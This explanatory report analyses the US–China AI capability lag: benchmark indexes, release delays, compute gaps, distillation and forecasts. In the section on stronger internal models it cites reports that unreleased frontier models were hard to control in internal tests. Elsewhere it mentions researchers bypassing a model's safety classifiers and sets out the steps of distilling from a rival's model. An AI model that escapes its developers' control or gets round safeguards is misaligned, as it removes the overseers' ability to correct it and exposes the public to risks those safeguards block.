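Kimi K3 did much worse on some other tests. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent. On FrontierMath it was also behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the leading US models at hacking.

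Epoch AI had tested Kimi K3 on only a few benchmarks at that point. scaling01 combined those results with some of Moonshot's to estimate a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The estimated score is between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The table compares the lags for Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day customers could first use it. The figure for the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, comes from Raschka's data. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot published them on 27 July, as promised, the lag on 16 July was 84 days.

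| Measure | Lag on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding ranking | None (Kimi K3 ahead) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | At least 7 months |

An invented example shows how one model can have such different lags. Three US models come out on 1 January, 1 April and 1 June. They score 40, 50 and 60 in coding and 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics. A Chinese model released on 1 July scores 62 in coding and 55 in mathematics. Its lag is the time since the release of the first US model with a higher weighted average of the two scores.

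| Weight on coding / mathematics | Chinese model's average | First US model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 62.0 | None | None |
| 80 / 20 | 60.6 | June (66) | 1 month |
| 50 / 50 | 58.5 | April (62.5) | 3 months |
| 0 / 100 | 55.0 | January (60) | At least 6 months |

The Intelligence Index of July 2026 gave most of its weight to the areas where Kimi K3 was strongest. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the index. Those weights may suit someone who wants a model to build websites or automate office software, but they are less suitable for judging whether a country has caught up in general. Scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

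The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical fit, rather than weights set by hand, to give more influence to benchmarks that separate models well. But people still choose which benchmarks go into it. The preliminary score for Kimi K3 relied on a small selection that included several FrontierMath results, where the model was weak. Kimi K3's lag might have been shorter if the selection had included more tests of agentic work.

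Tuning to public tests could also explain part of the pattern, but Kimi K3 did well on at least one test whose whole dataset is private. That test, AA-Briefcase, sets long office projects with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model a rating of 1,543 on it, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. Kimi K2.6, from April, was rated more than 700 points lower. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

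Kimi K3 brought China closer to the US on the Epoch index. The lag, counted from the first US model with a higher score, fell from 6.3 months in late May to 4.4 months in mid-July. It is less clear whether this progress was faster than usual, since thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a change of index

At first, Moonshot's next model looked even closer to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training, became available to customers on 23 October 2026. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 points above its predecessor. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) ranks it fourth overall.

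Most of the improvement was in agentic work. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 13 to 67 per cent, the best result Artificial Analysis had recorded. Its score on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, rose only from 23 to 25 per cent, while Opus 5.5 had 32. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 38 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research tasks carried out on a computer, compared with 63 for Opus 5.5 and 68 for GPT-6 Astra.

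Four days later the gap on the Intelligence Index was 12 points, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced version 5 of the index, on which Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now carried 60 per cent of the weight, a majority for the first time.

The private tests do not account for the whole change. Version 5 gives Terminal-Bench Science 15 per cent of the weight. If Artificial Analysis found the same 25-point difference between Kimi and Opus 5.5 as Moonshot did, that test alone contributes

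0.15 × 25 ≈ 4 points

of the 12. Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Kimi had almost equalled Opus 5.5. Kimi was level or ahead on three of the tests that stayed, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, so the remaining 8 points must come from the other five. At least three of those five use private questions: AA-Briefcase, a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0 and a harder version of CritPt.

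Artificial Analysis had revised the index several times that year, which makes its score gaps hard to compare over time.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Leading model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 points |
| 17 July | Kimi K3, 57 | Fable 5, 60 | 3 points |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 points |
| 27 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 points |

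The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), where Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro ties with Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 there but only 44 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the index had already become harder by then. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-Diamond because it was saturated, and gave more weight to held-out tests to prevent gaming. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* shows that Kimi K3's score fell from 57 to 44 over the summer and autumn, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 59 to 47.

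China's gap with the US in headline scores halved between April and July, partly because the test changed. Its apparent fall far behind in the last week of October was due entirely to another change of test.

### Three months behind in December 2026

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index together with version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Raschka used it to calculate the lags for open-weight models. For each major release, he took the day its weights became public and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. He did not count scores that fell slightly short.

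On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was about six months behind. Ergo scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached in June.

| Model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag shortens with each successive Chinese model in the table, but the table covers only three selected models and gives their lags on release day. The last model's lag had grown to 93 days by December.

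Raschka concludes that the Chinese and US open-weight leaders were about three months apart, based on the difference between their lags behind closed models. Counting directly from the day a Chinese open-weight model first reached 323 could give a different answer. Kimi K3 had not reached 323 when Moonshot released its weights in late July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed 323 by 4 November. Ergo came out on 1 December, so it was between one and four months behind the Chinese open-weight frontier.

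Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. The closed frontier had risen by at most 45 points in the 177 days since Fable 5 reached Ergo's level. At that pace, gaining 31 points would take at least four months, slightly longer than the measured lag.

The percentage gap varies widely between indexes, and even between versions of the same index. Stanford divided the gap by the lower rating. Calculated the same way, Kimi K3 is 9 per cent behind Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. It was 5 per cent behind Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index of 23 October and 26 per cent behind on the version released four days later.

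Lags are also easy to misreport. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had reached the level of a US model within 93 days. That count includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, but Kimi had already caught up with that model when the weights were published.

Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

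## Models that laboratories have not released

A laboratory can use a model before its customers can. Every lag calculated so far runs from one public release to another, so it compares what US and Chinese developers were offering customers. To compare the laboratories themselves, we would need to know when each model first worked internally.

The main estimates don't use those dates. CAISI compared "publicly released" models when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Epoch AI's table lists one Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no score.

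### Correcting for the release delay

The release delay is the time between a model's existence inside a laboratory and its public release. Suppose a US model exists from day u, and a Chinese model of equal ability exists from day c. The internal lag is c − u. If the US developer waits a days before release and the Chinese developer waits b days, the public lag is (c + b) − (u + a). Rearranging gives

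internal lag = public lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay.

With invented delays, the same public lag can represent very different internal lags:

| Public lag | US release delay | Chinese release delay | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |

The public lag for 31 December 2025 needs correcting on both sides. With Epoch AI's May 2026 scores and no tolerance, the lag was 8.5 months, counted from OpenAI's release of o3 on 16 April 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, which Epoch AI's table lists as the publication date. Counted from the announcement, the lag was 12.4 months, although the announced version may have differed from the released one.

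The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. It scores 148.22, above o3's 147.27, and Moonshot very probably had some version of it by 31 December 2025. If that version was as good as the released one, Chinese laboratories had already passed o3, and the next US model ahead of them was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The internal lag on 31 December was then 4.8 months plus however long OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it. If OpenAI had it for as long as the wait between o3's announcement and release, the internal lag was 8.6 months, almost the same as the public one.

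### When Claude Mythos Preview existed

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version became available inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing, and only for cyber security work. The company says its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction.

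Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners and calls "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Anthropic had spent the months in between improving Fable 5's safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about cyber security, biology, chemistry or distillation, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

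Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

The delay from first internal use to general release was 105 days, or about three and a half months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks into that period, nine weeks before the general release.

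Both ends of this period are uncertain. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. If staff had the weaker version on 24 February, the model reached its full strength later, on a date Anthropic has not published.

Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's abilities but not its hacking ability. Anthropic reports that classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's hacking tests. The company still reserves the latest version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

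### Kimi K3's lag with different starting dates

Kimi K3's shortest lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is 1.2 months, measured from the release of Fable 5. Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, so it would probably have scored higher than Kimi K3 too. If so, Kimi K3's lag depends on which of the two models is used to date the US frontier.

| Starting date | Event | Kimi K3's lag on 16 July |
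|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early Mythos Preview | 142 days (4.7 months) |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | 100 days (3.3 months) |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 | 37 days (1.2 months) |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after the suspension | 15 days (0.5 months) |

The claim that China is only weeks behind fits the June date. The internal lag starts between 24 February and 7 April, depending on how good the early version was.

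Any time Moonshot held Kimi K3 before releasing it shortens the internal lag. If it had the model for 30 days before release, the lag counted from 24 February falls from 142 days to 112. The two companies' delays would cancel out only if Moonshot had a working Kimi K3 by 2 April, before it released Kimi K2.6. That is possible, but Moonshot competes by publishing its models and would have had little reason to wait so long.

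The choice of date matters much less on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K3's public lag there was 4.4 months, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Counting from Mythos Preview's first internal use adds nine days. A model that one company holds back has little effect on the lag if another US company has already released something as good. The bigger unknown on this index is how long OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Pro before releasing it.

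### Stronger internal models in late 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at the companies and said both had struggled to make these models safe enough to release. They also said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

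Some of the evidence for these models is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

According to Mills, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

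Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Unlike holding back a finished model, delaying training postpones the model's existence as well as its release, so it gives Chinese laboratories time to narrow the gap between their internal models and Anthropic's.

The Axios report gives no test scores or dates for the unreleased models, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into months. Even if their scores were known, these models would not lengthen the current lag, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's public lag is counted from the beginning of September, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The correction for unreleased models depends on how long before September a US laboratory had a model that good.

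### What is known about Chinese laboratories

The published estimates don't include the dates when DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or ByteDance first used their models internally. They also don't show whether any of these companies has a much stronger model that it hasn't released. That leaves only indirect evidence from how the companies release their models.

Some evidence suggests short delays before release. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Max as a preview in April 2026, and ByteDance's leading model on Arena in March was also a preview, so neither company was waiting for a final version. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits, so Moonshot evidently did not delay its release until it had safeguards like those Anthropic built for Fable 5.

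DeepSeek had more time between releases in which it could have held an unreleased model. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) came nearly five months after DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025). DeepSeek must have had V4-Pro in some form for part of that time, but the release dates don't show for how long.

Frequent releases don't prove that the delay is short either. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 six weeks later, while still withholding Mythos Preview from the public. A Chinese company could do the same. It might also have a working model but lack the chips to serve it to many customers, or decide that a model is too dangerous to publish as open weights.

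### Why a shrinking public lag is ambiguous

In July 2026, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. It applied these figures to either the US–China gap or the gap between closed and open-weight models. The gap could have shrunk because Chinese laboratories were catching up, US companies were waiting longer to release their models, or both.

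An invented example shows how the public lag can shrink while the internal lag grows. Each column follows one level of ability, and the second column is set a year after the first.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory has the model | 1 January | 1 January |
| US release | 1 February | 1 June |
| Chinese laboratory has an equal model | 1 July | 1 September |
| Chinese release | 1 August | 1 October |
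| Public lag | 6 months | 4 months |
| Internal lag | 6 months | 8 months |

Someone who saw only the releases would conclude that China had gained two months, when it had in fact lost two.

US release delays had new causes in 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos-level ability until its safeguards were ready. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Anthropic has since promised to let government partners test some of its most capable models before broad release, which could delay releases further.

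These causes probably don't explain the whole decline. The middle of Lambert's range fell by 3.5 months, from 7.5 to 4. Fable 5's release also came 3.5 months after Mythos Preview's first internal use, but that delay shrinks the public lag only by the amount it exceeds earlier delays. If the delay for earlier US models was one month, the increase would explain 2.5 months of the drop, and only on tests where Fable 5 sets the starting date. Some earlier models also had long delays. For example, o3 was released nearly four months after it was announced.

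Holding a model back can also slow Chinese developers, because they cannot distil a model they cannot access. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for training competing models. Meanwhile, the US company can use the model for its own AI research. Both effects would lengthen the internal lag, but the increase would not appear in the public lag until later.

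If a US company never released its best model, there would be no release date from which to measure how many months behind Chinese models were. Chinese models could then overtake the best public US model and lead every ranking while still being well behind the unreleased one.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Developers could publish the date staff first used each major model and that early version's scores. Evaluators inside a laboratory could go further by giving successive internal models the same private tests and publishing the dated results later. They would need access to models the company doesn't plan to release, since pre-release testing would miss them. They would also have to work at all the leading US companies, because the gap starts when the first of them reaches a given level.

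Evaluators at US companies could establish only the US release delay. Without similar access in China, they could provide at most an upper limit on the internal lag. A Chinese company cannot release a model before it exists, so its internal lag behind a given US model can be no longer than the public lag plus the US delay.

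## Whether a past lag predicts the next one

Towards the end of 2026, some writers expected China's lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. That is one month more than CAISI's May estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index on 3 December. Nobody can check such a forecast without knowing which index it refers to.

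Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar range without naming a test. He writes that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That is longer than most published lags, perhaps because he has unreleased models in mind.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match US model capabilities that year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models ended the year between 4.8 and 8.5 months behind.

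In February 2026, Lambert (2026) thought the lag of open-weight models was holding steady at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in future (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*). By July, Lambert's own newsletter put the gap at three to five months, and in December it was three months on the Progress Index. The forecast was more accurate for hacking, where Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October.

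Dborin's trend line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026, was off by 93 days. Each of these forecasts was wrong by about three months or more on at least one index, and the lag on the Progress Index is itself about three months.

### How much less computing power China has

The strongest reason to expect a longer lag is China's shortage of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

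Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment at Horinger. From its size they estimated how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use, which was 286 megawatts across four buildings. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably installed. The three buildings already running hold about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90 per cent interval 36,000 to 141,000). Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

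China's disadvantage in chip production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

Smuggling would not close that gap. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it about 99 times as much computing power overall. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its computing power would rise elevenfold, to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

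Buying finished US chips would help China much more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, which would help its laboratories close the gap. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 Horingers. A forecast of China's lag is therefore partly a forecast of US export policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports keeping the export controls while cooperating with China on safety.

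Chinese companies are already using domestic chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has dropped its plans to sell AI chips abroad for now because demand in China exceeds supply. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to be used for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

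The software for these chips is still a handicap. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls it bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. China does have an advantage in electricity, and Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that its rapid expansion of power supply could help narrow the AI gap. But the added power helps only if China also has chips to use it.

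### Why a large difference in compute means a lag of months

A simple model shows how a large ratio can become a short time. Suppose the leader's effective training compute grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute counts both extra chips and better algorithms, since an algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result is worth as much as twice the chips. If the follower has the same algorithms but r times less compute, its lag in years is

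lag = log r / log g.

The table uses an invented growth rate of tenfold a year.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 7 times | 10 months |
| 25 times | 17 months |
| 33 times | 18 months |

In this model, doubling the leader's compute advantage adds only 3.6 months to the lag, whatever the advantage was before. A lag of three months would grow to nine only if the advantage roughly tripled.

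The model predicts longer lags than researchers have measured. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 used 33 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, which would imply a lag of 18 months, but xAI was less than two months ahead at the end of 2025. Either Alibaba used its compute much more efficiently than xAI did, or the compute estimates are wrong.

In December 2026, Anthropic released evidence that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discussed ways to measure AI progress so that companies could limit how fast it happens. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reported that Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,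 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

That is less than seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-Max. It is also within reach of a single Chinese data centre. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would need

10²⁶ / (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or about 36 days. At the ends of Cottier and Bye's interval, the run would take 20 or 80 days. Weak software could make it slower.

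The largest Claude models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could be exceptions. Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a hypothetical for Fable 5, and a run of that size at Horinger would take about three and a half months.

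But a single training run is a small part of what a laboratory does with its chips. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that bill.

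A Chinese company may have enough chips to train a model like a Claude from a few months ago, but too few to run the thousands of experiments Anthropic used to work out how to train it. This matters less if the company can learn the results some other way. Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If Anthropic can keep the methods behind that efficiency secret, China's shortage of compute for experiments could lengthen the lag.

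### How distillation shortens the path

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to fix software bugs as well as a US model does. It sends thousands of bugs to the US model and records the answers, including the steps the model took. It runs software tests and throws away the fixes that fail. It then trains its own model on the rest. For each bug x and recorded answer y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

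−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

This raises the probability that the developer's model will produce the same answer, token by token.

The recorded answers save the most effort on tasks the follower's model can hardly do. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts produces very few. If training on recorded answers first raises its success rate to one in 20, the developer can then continue with its own reinforcement learning, which will need on average a five-hundredth as many attempts per success.

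On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, by buying subscriptions to US models in bulk and training on the outputs. According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the agencies claimed that the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. The agencies also said this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it gave as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

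Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how many months distillation saved. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of how open-weight models keep up, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had also found algorithms that cut the complexity of attention calculations about tenfold. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. A shortage of chips gave the laboratories a reason to look for ways to reduce computation.

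The dates of Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggest that copying was not the only cause. Customers could use it 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. To copy Fable 5.1, Moonshot would have had to collect its outputs, train on them and test the result in under eight weeks. That is possible because K3.1 Pro was only a further-trained version of Kimi K3, but Moonshot could equally have used older US models or its own methods.

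### Staying close without overtaking

A developer that relied entirely on distillation would always trail the leader by at least the time it takes to collect the leader's outputs, train a model and release it. If that took four months, its lag on release day would be at least four months, however fast the leader's scores were rising. If the leader stopped releasing models, the follower would reach the level of the last one and then stop improving. A developer could therefore stay a steady few months behind and still be unable to take the lead.

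In practice the limit is less strict. Suppose a US model has a 60 per cent chance of fixing each bug in a set. If a Chinese developer asks for five independent fixes per bug and keeps those that pass the tests, it will have a correct fix for 99 per cent of the bugs. A model trained on these fixes could fix more bugs at the first attempt than the US model. It could also learn from several US models with different strengths. But filtering produces no examples for bugs that none of those models can fix, so the developer needs its own research or reinforcement learning to go further.

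Chinese models have already led on individual tests. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result Artificial Analysis had recorded on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain these results, but one test is limited evidence that a country can lead. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese model were the first to reach a new level on several held-out tests in different fields.

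Another test is whether the lag grows when followers lose access to the leader's best model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect an attempt at distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. If Chinese developers depended on the best Claude model, the models they trained after June 2026 should have lagged further behind. On the Progress Index, the release-day lag of Moonshot's models fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend on distillation, because the classifiers may miss some attempts and Moonshot could have used other companies' models.

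### Copying a known result, and the next jump

A follower can save time even without using the leader's outputs. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 ideas at $10 million each, finds one that works and spends $50 million training a model with it, for a total of $250 million. A competitor that knows which idea worked needs only one trial and the final run, for $60 million. It may learn which idea that was from published papers, former employees or the way the new product behaves. Even knowing that something is possible can keep a competitor from giving up on it too early. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories build on each other's published work, so when one of them reproduces a method, the others soon benefit.

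On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and OpenAI's o1 scores 142.5, according to 机器之心. The two models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so most of the improvement came from the later stage of training. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview.

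Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The average lag over a whole cycle will be too long just before the follower catches up and too short just after the leader's next jump.

The effect of a jump on the lag depends on the counting method. Suppose a US company releases a model on 1 January, a Chinese company matches it on 1 May, and the US company releases a much better one on 2 May. CAISI counts from the release of the matched model, so it would find no lag on 1 May and a lag of four months on 2 May. Under Epoch AI's method, the lag would start from zero on 2 May and grow by a day each day. Most readers want to know how long China will take to catch up, and that time becomes longer on 2 May whichever method is used.

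Rankings change just as suddenly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth in mid-September, after four US companies released new models. In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Jumps have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading companies released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era of language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic now release one every 51 days.

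Anthropic may already have made a further US jump with a model it hasn't released. Kaplan's post includes scores for three unreleased models, the strongest of which scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the index. Fable 5.2, the best released model, scores 179.4. Anthropic's public models gained 4.7 points in the nearly three months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap represents about four months of progress.

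Amodei says Anthropic will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This could shorten China's lag by at most the length of the delay, and only if no other US company reaches that model's level first.

### What an average of past lags can support

An average is most useful for predicting the same measurement over a short period. If the pattern of 2026 continues on the Progress Index, China's lag will swing widely even if the underlying race doesn't change. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about 100 days later. Another 100 days would put the next Chinese record in mid-February 2027. By then Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 164 days behind, or more than five months. A successor as close to the frontier as the last two would bring China's lag back down to two or three months.

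Ahmed's nine months could also come true in this way. The lag on the Progress Index is counted from 1 September 2026, when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so it will reach nine months on 1 June 2027 unless a Chinese model has passed Fable 5.1 by then. Kimi K3.1 Pro had equalled that score by October, so this would require a gap of seven months between Chinese records, which would be long by recent standards. A nine-month lag would be much less surprising on CAISI's tests, where Chinese models have been six to eight months behind.

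Averages over longer periods contain less information than the length of the period suggests. Epoch AI's seven-month figure averages almost three years of daily lags, but those lags all depend on a small number of record-setting releases. The maximum lag, 14 months, comes from a single wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4. A few more record-setting releases could move the average by a month or more.

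Someone who knows only these averages can reasonably expect the best Chinese model of mid-2027 to be several months behind on whichever index produced the average, though an error of three months either way would not be surprising. This expectation assumes that US companies keep releasing their best models, that Chinese developers can still learn from them, and that export controls stay roughly as they are. The averages can't be used to estimate the chance that China takes the lead, because a lag, as usually defined, cannot fall below zero.

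## The AI 2027 scenario: why months could decide a race to self-improving AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A lag of a few months would matter far more under these conditions than it does now. If research sped up enough, the leading laboratory could make years of progress before a rival a few months behind began to accelerate.

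Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wanted the US to stay far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to make the systems safe.

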